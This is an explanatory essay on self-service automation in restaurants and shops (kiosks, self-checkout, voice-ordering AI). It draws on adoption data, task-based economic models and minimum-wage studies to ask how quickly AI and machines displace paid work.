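# Self-service automation in food service and the pace of AI labor displacement

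## What is self-service automation, and why might it tell us about AI and jobs?

Self-service automation means machines that let customers do part of a purchase that a paid worker used to do for them. Familiar examples are the ordering kiosk (a touch screen on which restaurant customers order, and usually pay, without a cashier) and self-checkout (a shop till at which customers scan and pay for their own goods, usually with one employee watching several machines). Cash machines, self-service fuel pumps and airport check-in screens are also examples. Some restaurants are now adding voice-ordering AI, software that talks with a customer, usually at a drive-through or on the phone, and enters the order. Unlike most newer AI, the older machines have been around for decades, so there is a long record of what happened to the workers afterwards.

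When a customer at a burger restaurant orders fries, a drink and a burger without onions, workers greet the customer, take the order and payment, cook the food, put the meal together and hand it over. Later they wipe the table, and if the burger came with onions, they remake it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Food and Beverage Serving and Related Workers* lists much the same duties and reports 3.8 million fast food and counter jobs in the United States in 2024.

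The table shows who does each of these tasks once a machine is installed. Self-checkout is used in shops, so its column describes a grocery purchase.

| Task | Ordering kiosk | Phone app | Self-checkout | Voice-ordering AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Nobody, or a worker who helps at the screens | Nobody | Attendant, if anyone | Software |
| Taking the order | Customer | Customer | Customer, by scanning | Software |
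| Payment | Customer, usually | Customer | Customer | Worker |
| Cooking and assembly | Worker | Worker | Does not arise | Worker |
| Handing over | Worker | Worker | Customer, who bags the goods | Worker |
| Cleaning | Worker | Worker | Worker | Worker |
| Fixing mistakes | Worker | Worker | Attendant | Worker |

Most of the restaurant rows still end with a worker. O*NET's *Fast Food and Counter Workers*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, is consistent with this: only four of its 28 tasks are mainly about recording orders or handling money. Those four are important, though. Accepting payment scores 85 out of 100 for importance, tied for the highest on the list. The scores also don't measure how much time each task takes, and a cashier in the lunch rush may do almost nothing except take orders and money.

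Losing a task differs from losing a job. Suppose a kiosk saves each of six workers twenty minutes per shift. The restaurant gains two hours of labor but still needs all six workers. The manager can send somebody home early, have the tables cleaned more thoroughly, or get the fries out faster. A whole job becomes unnecessary only when enough spare time accumulates in one place and on one shift.

### Moving a task to the customer

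The table also separates two changes that people often group together as automation. Software takes the order with voice-ordering AI, while customers enter their own orders at a kiosk. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) is named for the second kind of change, in which a machine allows a task to move from a paid worker to the unpaid customer. Its case was the fuel pump, where self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump.

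They present self-service as a way around a technical problem. Many service tasks need someone on the spot who can see, understand speech and cope with the unexpected, and for a long time computers did this badly. The customer is always there and already knows what to order, so they can enter "no onions" by pressing buttons on a touch screen, and the machine doesn't have to interpret the request.

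True automation reduces the labor that goes into a sale, whereas customer-employee substitution shifts some of it from paid employees to customers, whose labor the statistics don't count. If a restaurant sells as many burgers as before with fewer paid hours, its output per paid hour rises, but part of that gain is work that customers now do for free. Part of it may be real, because a kiosk, unlike a cashier, doesn't have to be paid while there is no queue. Basker and colleagues accept that less idle time can raise true productivity, but they argue that measured productivity overstates the gain.

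### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the standard account of what happens to the demand for workers after a machine takes over a task. It treats production as a range of tasks, each done by either labor or capital, meaning machines and software. The tasks run from N−1 to N. Machines do those up to a point I, and workers do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, labor's share of income is N − I. Automation shrinks that share by raising I, while new tasks that people do better than machines enlarge it by raising N.

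To get from the share to the demand for labor, they use an identity:

wage bill = value added × labor share

The wage bill is everything employers pay for labor, and value added is sales minus the cost of supplies. Automation affects the wage bill in two opposing ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labor when a machine takes over workers' tasks, which lowers the labor share, the fraction of value added paid to workers. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labor when lower costs or better service increase sales, which raises value added.

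A hypothetical example shows how large the productivity effect must be to keep the wage bill from falling. Suppose a restaurant has value added of $100 an hour and pays $60 of it in wages, and kiosks then cut labor's share from 60% to 55%. Value added has to rise to about $109 for the wage bill to stay at $60. If it rises only to $102, the wage bill drops 6.5%, to $56.10, even though the restaurant has become more productive. The model doesn't specify whether that drop comes from fewer workers, shorter hours or lower pay.

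New tasks are the other counterweight to displacement, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call "reinstatement". They estimate that in the United States, displacement cut labor demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while reinstatement added 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement cut it by 0.70% a year and reinstatement added only 0.35%. They inferred these figures by measuring how labor's share changed in each industry, subtracting what changes in wages and capital costs would explain, and attributing the remainder to automation or new tasks. The estimates are decent evidence that displacement can outpace reinstatement, but they are not evidence about the effect of any particular till.

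### So-so technology

In this model, a highly productive machine threatens workers less than a mediocre one, because it brings a large productivity effect along with the displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre kind so-so technology, which is good enough to replace workers but not to raise productivity much. The productivity effect is proportional to the money saved, so the danger is greatest where wages were already low. This is true of fast food, where the median fast food and counter worker earned $14.65 an hour in May 2024, compared with $23.80 across all occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

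Self-checkout has become the usual example, although the 2019 paper used automated customer service. A later brief by Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera, summarized in Brown's *How the U.S. tax code promotes 'excessive automation'*, calls self-checkout a "double whammy" because it displaces workers and adds little to productivity. The reasoning is that an average shopper scans groceries more slowly than a practiced cashier. In MIT News' *Study*, Acemoglu describes the machines as "labor-shifting" rather than productivity-increasing.

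*How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, replies that this compares the wrong things. Shoppers are slower than cashiers, but they also spend time waiting for cashiers, and that time should count. Counting it can favor self-checkout even when the shopper is slower. If a cashier takes one minute to ring up a basket, the shopper waits for that minute too, so the sale uses two person-minutes, not counting time in the queue. A shopper who needs ninety seconds alone at a machine uses one and a half.

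Self-checkout can be slower per basket and still save time overall. ITIF says that it does, but gives no timings, and the calculation above leaves out the attendant and any baskets that jam the machine. Saving shoppers time also doesn't in itself help the cashier. It raises demand for labor only if it leads to more sales, in that shop or elsewhere.

ITIF also argues that companies that kept buying poor machines would lose business to companies that did not. In *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, Brown reports Acemoglu's answer that a company can have its own reasons to buy one. It may be able to push costs onto customers who have nowhere else to go. The machine may cost about as much as the worker, so the company gains little by switching but has no reason to weigh the harm to the worker. Companies are also swayed by hype and by the hope of getting ahead while the technology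 matures. Acemoglu concedes that self-checkout could become properly efficient in ten or fifteen years, once it can read a whole cart without scanning, so a machine that is "so-so" now may not stay that way.

Even critics treat the label as a matter of degree. Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout* quotes an MIT task force that granted the machines probably raise productivity somewhat, since firms would otherwise have kept cashiers. That seems right. The dispute is over how large the gain is relative to the displacement, which cannot be determined from the model.

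### What a flat job count can hide

Job counts are the easiest evidence to use. In 2024, Meyersohn reported for CNN that employment in quick-service and fast-casual restaurants was nearly 150,000 jobs, or 3%, above its pre-pandemic level (*McDonald's touchscreen kiosks were feared as job killers. Instead, something surprising happened*). The article also said McDonald's was moving cashiers into other roles, including a new one helping customers use the kiosks. These facts don't establish that the kiosks displaced nobody.

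The count is not enough to support that conclusion, partly because it leaves out jobs that were never created. If a chain opens 100 restaurants with 24 workers each instead of the 26 it would otherwise have needed, it dismisses no one but has 200 fewer jobs than it would have had. In a growing industry, total employment can keep rising while this happens.

Hours can also fall while the number of workers stays the same. In O*NET's survey, 63% of fast food and counter workers worked less than 40 hours a week, which gives managers plenty of room to cut shifts without laying anyone off. Retail workers interviewed in the Brookings article said this had happened to them. One cashier said of the self-checkout machines, "They use them because they cut us out. Cut our hours, cut our manpower." These interviews describe what workers experienced but do not establish that the machines were the cause,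 since managers cut hours for many reasons.

High turnover also lets restaurants reduce their staff without layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 1.16 million openings a year between 2024 and 2034 in food and beverage serving, a group with 5.0 million jobs. Growth accounts for only about 27,000 of those openings, and nearly all the rest come from people leaving the occupation. A restaurant that wants a smaller crew can wait a few weeks and not replace the next person who quits.

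To determine how kiosks affected jobs or pay, then, researchers have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the kiosks. They can't observe the counterfactual, so they approximate it, for example by following similar restaurants that did not install the machines. How far to trust a study depends largely on how good the approximation is.

None of this shows that hidden displacement took place, because the count would also be flat if kiosks had displaced no one. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, face the same difficulty with generative AI. They sort American industries by exposure, which is the share of tasks that a technology could perform or speed up, not a forecast of job loss. Up to the first quarter of 2026, they find no relation between exposure to language models and the jobs that businesses added or cut.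 Their model of a slow effect predicts this result, but they acknowledge that it would also occur if AI had no effect on jobs.

### From a working machine to fewer paid hours

People who argue about automation often fail to distinguish between capability (what a machine can do), installation (how widely businesses have adopted it) and displacement (how many paid hours disappear). Esposito and Zhang similarly treat technical capability, commercial scale and labor-market adjustment as distinct stages. The gaps between these stages can be long. According to Meyersohn, there was talk as early as 1999 that an electronic order-taker might replace staff at McDonald's, a quarter of a century before the job figures above. We can use the self-service record to ask how long it takes for a working machine to lead to fewer paid hours, and what determines that time.

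Cost is an obvious candidate, provided it includes the cost of mistakes. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a business gives a task to AI only when the machine, plus the paid time people spend checking and correcting it, costs no more than a person doing the whole task. At $14.65 an hour, a minute of order-taking costs a restaurant about 24 cents. If a worker has to step in for an average of twelve seconds per order, the machine saves about 20 cents of labor, so it has to cost less than that per order. The orders that need help may also take longer than average. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which is about automated reviews inside organizations, points out that a success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases cost more than average. The 48 seconds saved per order lower the wage bill only if the manager can use them to shorten shifts.

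The speed of automation may matter as much as its cost. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts paid hours across the economy by 4.6%. When the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by a quarter of one percent and recover after about seven years, because businesses have time to expand and new products create jobs. The model covers a whole economy and includes no measurements of restaurants. But if it is even roughly right, two equally capable machines could affect workers very differently depending on how quickly businesses install them.

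## How fast did kiosks and self-checkout spread?

Restaurants sold food through machines long before they had computers. At an automat, kitchen staff loaded sandwiches and slices of pie into small compartments from behind, and customers dropped coins into a slot to open the glass door and take one. The first automat opened in Berlin in 1895. Horn & Hardart brought the idea to Philadelphia in 1902 and to New York in 1912, and it did well while a cup of coffee cost a nickel. The machines still worked after the Second World War, but prices rose beyond what the coin slots could handle, many customers moved to the suburbs, and hamburger chains served hot food just as quickly. Horn & Hardart closed its last automat in 1991.

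### Self-checkout

*Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Schneider and Harknett, 2024) dates self-checkout to 1986, when Kroger installed the first machines in its Atlanta stores. It spread slowly, though admirers at the time called it a "revolution in the supermarket". A survey by FMI, the American food retailers' trade association, put self-checkout at 30% of transactions in 2021, almost double the share in 2018, Fortune (2023) reported. That implies about 16% in 2018, 32 years after the first machines, when cashiers still handled most of the rest. Canadian Grocer gives FMI figures of 23% for 2019 and 29% for 2020. In the 2026 edition of the survey, Markenson (2026) puts self-checkout at one-third and regular cashier lanes at about 60%.

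The pandemic seems to have sped up a rise in self-checkout that had already started. Schneider and Harknett write that adoption "skyrocketed" during the pandemic, and Retail Customer Experience's *Grocery self checkout surges faster than many consumers wish* (2022) reports that self-checkout doubled after it began, but in FMI's figures the doubling starts from 2018. The share rose by about seven points in 2019, before Covid-19 reached American shops, by six in 2020, and by only about three in total since 2021. FMI may not hear from the same retailers each year, so a difference of a point or two means little.

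In 2021, 96% of the retailers in FMI's survey offered self-checkout, but 30% of transactions went through it. A company can offer self-checkout in only some of its stores, and many shoppers in those stores still go to a cashier. Schneider and Harknett asked workers about their own workplaces. They found that 58% of grocery workers said their workplace had self-checkout, compared with 41% in department and general merchandise stores, 25% in pharmacies and 5% in clothing shops. They recruited employees of large companies through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and pooled several rounds of answers, so these figures are rough estimates of the share of stores with self-checkout.

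Some published figures are much higher than FMI's. Payments Dive reported an estimate by VideoMining, a firm that studies shoppers, that self-checkout handled 55% of US grocery transactions in 2022 and made up 48% of registers. A 2026 study of 39 retailers by Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, arrived at 54%. The university describes this as a share of store transactions, but Kiosk Marketplace's *Self-checkout's shrink problem persists, report says* (2026) specifies that the figure covers only stores that have self-checkout.

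That qualification may explain most of the gap. If self-checkout takes 54% of transactions where it exists and a third overall, then stores with machines handle about 61% of all transactions, which is close to the 58% of grocery workers who said their stores had them. The match could be a coincidence, since the samples differ and Hopkins did not specifically survey US grocers. VideoMining's figure is harder to reconcile with FMI's, unless most of the stores it studied had the machines. All these figures also count a carton of milk and a full cart equally, as one transaction. Shoppers with small baskets probably use the machines more, and if so, customers scan a smaller share of groceries themselves than the transaction figures suggest.

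Retailers are still buying self-checkout machines. Suppliers delivered nearly 205,000 worldwide in 2024, according to Datos Insights' *Retailers Invest in Self-checkout Solutions Despite Shrinkage Concerns*. They delivered nearly 220,000 in 2025, the second-highest total on record, according to the same firm's *Global Self-Checkout Shipments Return to Historic Highs*. The American market shrank in 2024, when some chains were removing machines, and recovered in 2025. Deliveries include replacements for old machines, so they overstate how fast self-checkout is spreading. Datos Insights forecasts nearly 2.3 million installed machines by 2031.

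### Ordering kiosks at McDonald's

McDonald's was developing electronic ordering by 1999, but kiosks took another decade to appear in significant numbers. *Kiosks killing jobs?* (Maras, 2016) reports that the company installed 840 of them across Europe in 2011. That year, a trade association found that 21% of fast-food businesses were planning to introduce kiosks. In the United States, installations lagged well behind plans. By November 2016, McDonald's had converted only about 500 of its more than 14,000 American restaurants to a new format with kiosks and table service (Reuters, *McDonald’s Is Rolling Out Table Service Across the U.S*, 2016).

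Then it went quickly. Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2021), in *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through*, telephoned most of the chain's US restaurants every year and from 2017 asked whether they had touch-screen ordering:

| Year | US McDonald's restaurants with touch-screen ordering |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 20.3% |
| 2018 | 53.3% |
| 2019 | 72.4% |
| 2020 | 72.6% |

The 2017 figure is the shakiest, because it is based on answers for only about half of that year's restaurants. Still, the pace is close to the company's own schedule. McDonald's planned to add kiosks to 1,000 US restaurants a quarter for eight or nine quarters, according to PYMNTS's *More Than 70 Percent Of Consumers Have Used Self-Checkout In Grocers*. Across about 14,000 restaurants, the rise between 2017 and 2018 works out to roughly 1,150 a quarter, and the rise in the following year to about 670.

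The rollout nearly stopped in 2020. That year, 84% of the restaurants in the survey were operating only through the drive-through and delivery. Nearly three-quarters had kiosks, but most of those restaurants didn't let customers inside to use them. Using the 2020 figure to estimate how much ordering had moved to customers would therefore have given a number that was far too high.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since. McDonald's doesn't report what share of its sales comes from kiosks or from the app. The nearest published figure is for its loyalty program, which customers join through the app. McDonald's (2026) reported nearly $37 billion in sales to loyalty members in 2025, a little over a quarter of its total of more than $139 billion. This figure provides almost no information about kiosk use, and it is only a rough proxy for app orders, because members can also collect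 points when they order at the counter and the program covers 70 markets rather than the whole company.

### Other chains, and the record side by side

Adoption varied widely among other chains. At Panera, a bakery-café chain that adopted kiosks early, web, mobile and kiosk orders together made up 5% of company sales in 2014, according to Maras. In 2024, Restaurant Dive reported that kiosks had become the largest and most profitable ordering channel at Shake Shack, a burger chain. The chain had planned to put them in all of its roughly 460 restaurants, and Restaurant Business' *Shake Shack couldn't be happier with its kiosks* reported that the work was ahead of schedule. Subway, Chick-fil-A and Starbucks used kiosks little or not at all in 2024, Meyersohn reported.

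Some of the holdouts have since turned to kiosks. Datos Insights' *Hunger for Kiosks Grows as the Technology Extends Beyond Fast Food*, which runs to June 2025, reports that Subway and Dunkin' are investing in them faster and that Jack in the Box has them at around 1,500 sites. Starbucks is trying them in Japan and South Korea, where local coffee chains have also bought them. The firm counts almost 450,000 kiosks worldwide, nearly a third of them in the United States, and forecasts almost 750,000 by 2030. Restaurants often have several kiosks, so these totals don't show what share of restaurants have them.

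Sales figures are even less complete. Qu's *2026 State of Digital & Beyond* found that 57% of restaurant brands made more than a quarter of their sales through digital channels in 2025, up eight percentage points from a year earlier. Qu sells ordering software, and its figure is a share of brands rather than of sales and doesn't separate the digital channels.

| Case | First working machine | About half of sites had it | Present reach |
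|---|---|---|---|
| Automats | 1895 in Berlin, 1902 in the US | Never | Horn & Hardart closed its last in 1991 |
| Self-checkout, US grocery stores | 1986 | No good figure for stores; 96% of surveyed retailers offered it in 2021 | About one-third of transactions |
| Kiosks, US McDonald's | No firm date; in development by 1999 | 2018 | 73% of restaurants in 2020; no good figure since, and none for share of sales |
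| Kiosks, Shake Shack | No good figure | No good figure | Planned for every restaurant; largest ordering channel in 2024 |
| Kiosks, all chains worldwide | No firm date | No good figure | Almost 450,000 machines in mid-2025 |
| App ordering, US McDonald's | Pilot planned for early 2017 | Late 2017, if the national launch kept to plan | No good figure; loyalty members account for about a quarter of sales worldwide |

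McDonald's took about nineteen years to go from developing electronic ordering to having kiosks in half of its American restaurants. Most of the delay came before the company committed to kiosks, and the rise from 3.5% of restaurants to half took only about the last two years. Once self-service had started at American fuel stations, it spread more slowly, from 8% of stations in 1972 to 80% in 1997, but there thousands of owners were deciding separately. A forecast extrapolated from McDonald's trend in 2016 would have been far too low for 2019, and one made in 2019 the same way would have been too high for 2020.

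### What set the pace

Cost partly explains the long wait. In 2016 McDonald's executives put the price of installing kiosks at $50,000 to $60,000 per restaurant, Reuters reported. Ashenfelter and Jurajda's survey suggests that a typical entry-level McDonald's worker earned about $8.50 an hour that year, so the kiosks cost the same as 5,900 to 7,100 hours of wages. A restaurant that used them to cut one eight-hour shift a day would have recovered the cost in two to two and a half years, ignoring payroll taxes and repairs.

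McDonald's did not promise to cut shifts, and its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, did not expect the number of workers to fall. The company pitched the new format to restaurant owners as a way to raise sales. In a company video, a British executive credited it with 8% growth in downtown London. That figure comes from a sales pitch, and the format included more than kiosks, but the pitch shows how kiosks can spread quickly without anyone planning to cut hours. Self-checkout machines are also expensive, at $14,000 to $40,000 each according to Retail Customer Experience, or $84,000 to $240,000 for a row of six.

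Most of the money for kiosks had to come from franchisees, the independent owners who run 95% of McDonald's restaurants in the United States. Some were reluctant in 2016, when labor costs were rising and sales were growing slowly, and the company offered to help with money or financing. Ashenfelter and Jurajda found that kiosks spread at a similar rate in franchised and company-owned restaurants. Owners' reluctance may have delayed the whole program or made it more expensive for the company, but it doesn't seem to have made franchised restaurants lag behind once the program was under way.

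Remodeling probably mattered more. McDonald's bundled the kiosks with digital menu boards, table service and renovated dining rooms, and analysts noted in 2016 that only half of its US restaurants had been renovated recently. Adding kiosks during a renovation causes little extra disruption, so an owner who has just finished one has good reason to wait. A McDonald's franchisee typically spends up to $450,000 per decade on required remodels, according to ABC News' *McDonald's plans $8.5 billion modernization by 2036* (2026), so kiosks at the 2016 price would be about an eighth of that.

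The company's next round of technology follows the same cycle. Its new plan asks franchisees for an additional $800,000, and McDonald's will pay part of that. According to the company's announcement, *McDonald’s Advances NEXT Strategy To Become First Choice for More Customers* (2026), this support will total about $8.5 billion through 2036, partly as rent relief, and each market will schedule the work around what franchisees can manage and the return they can expect. McDonald's has more than 46,000 restaurants and long experience with such upgrades, and its timetable is still ten years.

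Cash was a problem for kiosks, as it had been for the automats. A restaurant whose kiosks take only cards still needs a staffed till for customers who pay cash. Meyersohn reported in 2024 that some McDonald's franchisees were only then rolling out kiosks that accept cash and give change. The problem is fading as people carry less cash. According to Markenson, cards accounted for 81% of American food retailers' sales in 2025, a share that has risen significantly over the past decade.

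A kiosk also has to send the order to the kitchen, process the payment, and show when an item has sold out. In Maras's article, Tom Radtke, who sold such systems, wondered how restaurants would fit "another layer of ordering, transaction processing" into the building. Ten years later, this seems to be the main difficulty for large chains. *QSRs move beyond tech testing to launch* (Gritton, 2026) describes a Coresight Research survey, conducted in the summer of 2026, of 147 executives at American fast-food companies with at least 200 locations. Coresight found that digital technology was widespread, but that only about half of operators got meaningful benefits from even the most common kinds. It concluded that the next step was to connect the systems. Two restaurant hardware vendors, Zebra and Elo, were partners in the research and could profit from that conclusion, but vendors have little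 reason to invent a finding that about half of operators see little benefit.

Customers also have to change their habits, and they do so unevenly. In 2016 an executive at Acrelec, a kiosk supplier, told Maras that 90% of French customers used a kiosk when one was available. That figure may have been generous, but no comparable American figure comes close. CSP's *Most 7-Eleven rewards members use self-checkout but few use it every time* reports a survey of the chain's loyalty members in which 69% used self-checkout at convenience stores, but only 7% did so on every visit and another 20% most of the time. Age-restricted purchases and technical faults were among the deterrents. The bowling chain Bowlero installed kiosks at its lanes, but according to Meyersohn they sat idle because neither staff nor customers had learned to use them properly.

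The pandemic sped up the spread of self-checkout and slowed that of kiosks. Grocery stores stayed open and their customers wanted to keep their distance, while restaurants closed the dining rooms where the kiosks stood. Afterwards, a labor shortage gave grocers another reason to buy machines, and Retail Customer Experience named it as the cause of the expansion in 2022. The shortage has since eased, with the share of food retailers reporting trouble recruiting and keeping staff falling from an earlier 52% to 26% in 2025, according to Markenson.

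## Do higher wages speed up self-service automation?

A machine costs about the same whatever the local wage, so every pay rise makes it cheaper relative to a worker. Ed Rensi, a former chief executive of McDonald's in the United States, made this argument in 2016, when fast-food workers were campaigning for $15 an hour. According to Fox Business' *Fmr. McDonald's USA CEO*, he said that a $35,000 robotic arm was cheaper than an inefficient employee earning $15 an hour to bag French fries, and he predicted heavy job losses.

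Fox Business' *Former McDonald's CEO* calculated that the arm would pay for itself after 2,333 hours, a little more than six months at 12 hours a day, not counting maintenance and repairs. That assumes the arm replaces a paid worker for every hour it runs, but few restaurants have someone who only bags fries for 12 hours a day. Rensi was also describing a kitchen robot rather than an ordering kiosk, but the same reasoning applies to kiosks, whose costs are better known.

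### How many hours must a kiosk save?

Kiosks that cost a restaurant $55,000, the middle of the range McDonald's gave in 2016, work out to about $30 a day over five years. To cover that, they have to save 3 paid hours a day at a wage of $10 an hour, or 1.5 hours at $20.

The table adds the $16 minimum wage for California's fast-food workers before April 2024, and a cheaper installation of four kiosks at $5,000 each. *Let Them Eat Big Macs®, Crunchwraps®, and Whoppers®* (Owen, Ripley-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) gives $5,000 as the minimum price of one kiosk.

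| Hourly wage | Hours to save per day if kiosks cost $55,000 | Hours to save per day if kiosks cost $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| $16 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| $20 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Going from $16 to $20 is a 25% raise, but it lowers the break-even point by only about 23 minutes of saved labor a day. The raise changes the decision only for restaurants whose expected savings fall within that range. For example, a restaurant that expects to save four hours a day should buy the kiosks even at $16, and one that expects to save one hour should not buy them even at $20. With the cheaper kiosks, the range is only about eight minutes.

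A raise can still affect when an owner buys kiosks. If the $55,000 kiosks save four hours of labor a day, they pay for themselves in about 2.4 years at $16 an hour and 1.9 years at $20. The shorter payback might lead the owner to buy them before a new fryer.

The calculation leaves out several costs. Kiosks need maintenance, software and sometimes a loan, which raise the number of work hours they must save to cover their cost. Payroll taxes and insurance lower that number, because they make an hour of work cost the employer more than the wage. The restaurant may also need someone to help customers use the kiosks, and those hours must be subtracted from the hours saved.

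Extra sales could matter more than any of these. Suppose a restaurant sells $8,000 of food a day and keeps 40 cents of each additional dollar after paying for ingredients and extra labor. If kiosks raise sales by 1%, the restaurant gains $32 a day. That covers the cost of the kiosks even if they save no labor hours, so an owner who expects this gain has a reason to buy them at almost any wage.

### Kiosks and minimum wages at McDonald's

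The most direct test comes from Ashenfelter and Jurajda's telephone survey of McDonald's restaurants, which covered Big Mac prices, hourly pay for entry-level crew, and kiosks. The survey reached 80% of the chain's US restaurants in 2016 and 71% in 2020, and produced 52,281 observations, each for one restaurant in one year.

The timing was good for a study of wages. States and cities raised their minimum wages about three hundred times between 2010 and 2020, mostly after 2015, while others left theirs alone. Ashenfelter and Jurajda could therefore ask whether kiosks arrived sooner where the minimum wage rose. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

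kiosk introduced this year = β × log(minimum wage) + restaurant effect + year effect

The left side is 1 in the year a restaurant introduces kiosks and 0 before. The restaurant effect removes lasting differences between restaurants, such as location, and the year effect removes anything that changed for the whole chain at once. A positive β would mean that restaurants were more likely to introduce kiosks when the minimum wage had risen more for them than for other restaurants.

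Instead, β was −0.179. Taken literally, a 10% higher minimum wage made a restaurant about 1.7 percentage points less likely to introduce kiosks in a given year. It would be odd if more expensive labor discouraged owners from installing labor-saving machines. The estimate is also not significant at the strict 1% level that Ashenfelter and Jurajda use, although it would be just significant at the more common 5% level. It may reflect the order in which the company happened to introduce kiosks in different states.

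Four years is also a short time to see investment decisions, so they then compared 2020 with 2010, when they assume no restaurant had kiosks. This time β was −0.002, with a standard error of 0.031. Given that margin of error, a 10% rise in the minimum wage would have changed the share of restaurants with kiosks by at most about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. The finding still appears in the journal version, *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (2022).

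The result is less certain for restaurants in places with their own city or county minimum wage and for company-owned restaurants, where the four-year estimates were positive but very imprecise. The survey recorded only whether a restaurant had kiosks, so the data would not show if owners in high-wage areas bought six screens instead of three, or closed the counter and had everyone order on screens.

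McDonald's restaurants responded to higher minimum wages by raising prices. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised crew pay by about 7% and the price of a Big Mac by about 1.4%, or six cents on a $4.50 sandwich. That price increase covered the entire raise if labor is 20% of the restaurant's costs, and about 70% of it if labor is 30%. Ashenfelter and Jurajda call this near-full pass-through. Raising prices probably made buying kiosks less urgent, although an owner who can raise prices still gains from cutting costs.

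They also found no effect of minimum wages on how many McDonald's restaurants opened or closed. However, they did not measure employment and say their findings don't rule out job losses. Restaurants could have cut shifts without buying any machines.

### When one company decides for everyone

The effect of local wages is hard to detect at McDonald's because much of the decision to install kiosks was national. Reuters reported in 2016 that Florida, New York and Southern California got the new format with kiosks first, and that San Francisco, Boston, Chicago and Seattle would start the following year. Florida had a lower minimum wage than New York or California, and Seattle, which had one of the highest in the country, was in the later group.

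Suppose rising wages in New York and California had persuaded McDonald's executives to develop kiosks. Once the company had paid for the software, trained its suppliers and redesigned the restaurants, it would have made sense to install kiosks in Texas too. Restaurants in Texas and New York would then get them at about the same time, so comparing the two states would show no effect of wages, even though wages had caused the whole program. The year effect in the equation above would absorb the effect of wages.

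The study is good evidence that local minimum wages did not determine which McDonald's restaurants got kiosks first, but much weaker evidence about why McDonald's wanted kiosks at all. Local wages could matter more where each owner decides whether to automate, as thousands of American fuel station owners did. Self-service pumps did spread more where minimum wages were higher.

Studies of many employers avoid part of this problem. In *People versus Machines*, Lordan and Neumark (2018) used American household surveys from 1980 to 2015 and classed jobs as automatable if they consisted largely of routine tasks. They found that after minimum-wage increases, a smaller share of employed low-skilled workers held automatable jobs. Low-skilled workers in such jobs were also more likely to end up without work or in a worse job.

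According to Ashenfelter and Jurajda's summary, *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-wage Jobs* (Aaronson and Phelan, 2019) found that employers' scope for replacing low-paid workers with technology was limited to routine cognitive jobs and may not extend to routine manual ones. Taking orders and payment seems to be routine cognitive work, and wiping tables routine manual work, so if the finding applies to restaurants, technology is more likely to replace cashiers than cleaners.

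These two studies cover far more workplaces than a single chain has, but they infer automation from the kinds of jobs that disappear. Ashenfelter and Jurajda observed the screens themselves but didn't observe what happened to jobs. The results can all be right, since higher wages may have reduced routine work across the economy without affecting the order in which McDonald's installed its screens.

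### California's $20 wage

In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour for workers at fast-food chains with at least 60 restaurants nationwide. Capital & Main (2026) reports that the raise potentially affected about 525,000 of the state's roughly 750,000 fast-food workers. Many of the affected workers already earned more than $16, so their average pay rose by much less than 25%.

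Economists still disagree about how California's fast-food minimum wage affected jobs. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) uses two government datasets built from employers' payroll records: the QCEW, short for Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, and the QWI, short for Quarterly Workforce Indicators. One year on, its median estimates put fast-food employment below what it would have been without the wage increase, by 3% in the QCEW and 1.5% in the QWI. After two years, the gap is about 3.5% in both.

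In a brief for the Cato Institute on the first version of the study, they calculated that California's fast-food employment fell by 2.7% relative to other states between September 2023 and September 2024. It had been growing slightly faster than elsewhere before that, and allowing for this trend raised the estimated loss to 3.2%. Adjusting for the rest of California's labor market instead gave 3.6%. Their median estimate was about 18,000 lost jobs, which they think is probably too low, partly because the data include restaurants that the law doesn't cover and cities whose minimum wage was already above $16.

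Dube's *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (2026) uses the same two sources and finds little or no job loss. It compares California with 20 states where the minimum wage is still $7.25, according to Altiorem's summary, *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*. A plain comparison of the QCEW figures gives a 1.4% fall in employment. Dube prefers to weight the other states so that their earlier employment trend matches California's, which reduces the fall to 0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Idaho and Utah make up 83% of that weighted comparison group. The QWI estimates range from a 0.6% fall to a 1.7% rise.

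Adjusting for earlier trends made the estimated loss larger for Clemens and colleagues and smaller for Dube. They chose different comparison states, and Dube's data go back to 2015, whereas the Cato brief's adjustment relies on the two years before the law. It is hard to say which approach is better, because California is unlike most other states and a gap of two or three percentage points is small enough for the choice of comparison to determine the result.

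Dube also found that workers became much less likely to leave, which affects the job counts. The QCEW counts everyone on the payroll during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. If a worker quits and a replacement starts within that period, the restaurant reports two people for one position. When fewer workers quit, the count falls even if the number of positions stays the same.

This can explain only part of the disagreement. About 25% to 30% of workers left in a normal quarter, and the law reduced that by three to six percentage points. In a restaurant with 25 positions and two-week pay periods, that means at most about 0.25 fewer departures per pay period, which would lower the reported count by roughly 1%, too little to account for a 3.5% loss. Clemens and colleagues find the same two-year loss in the QWI, whereas Dube's QWI data stop at the end of 2024.

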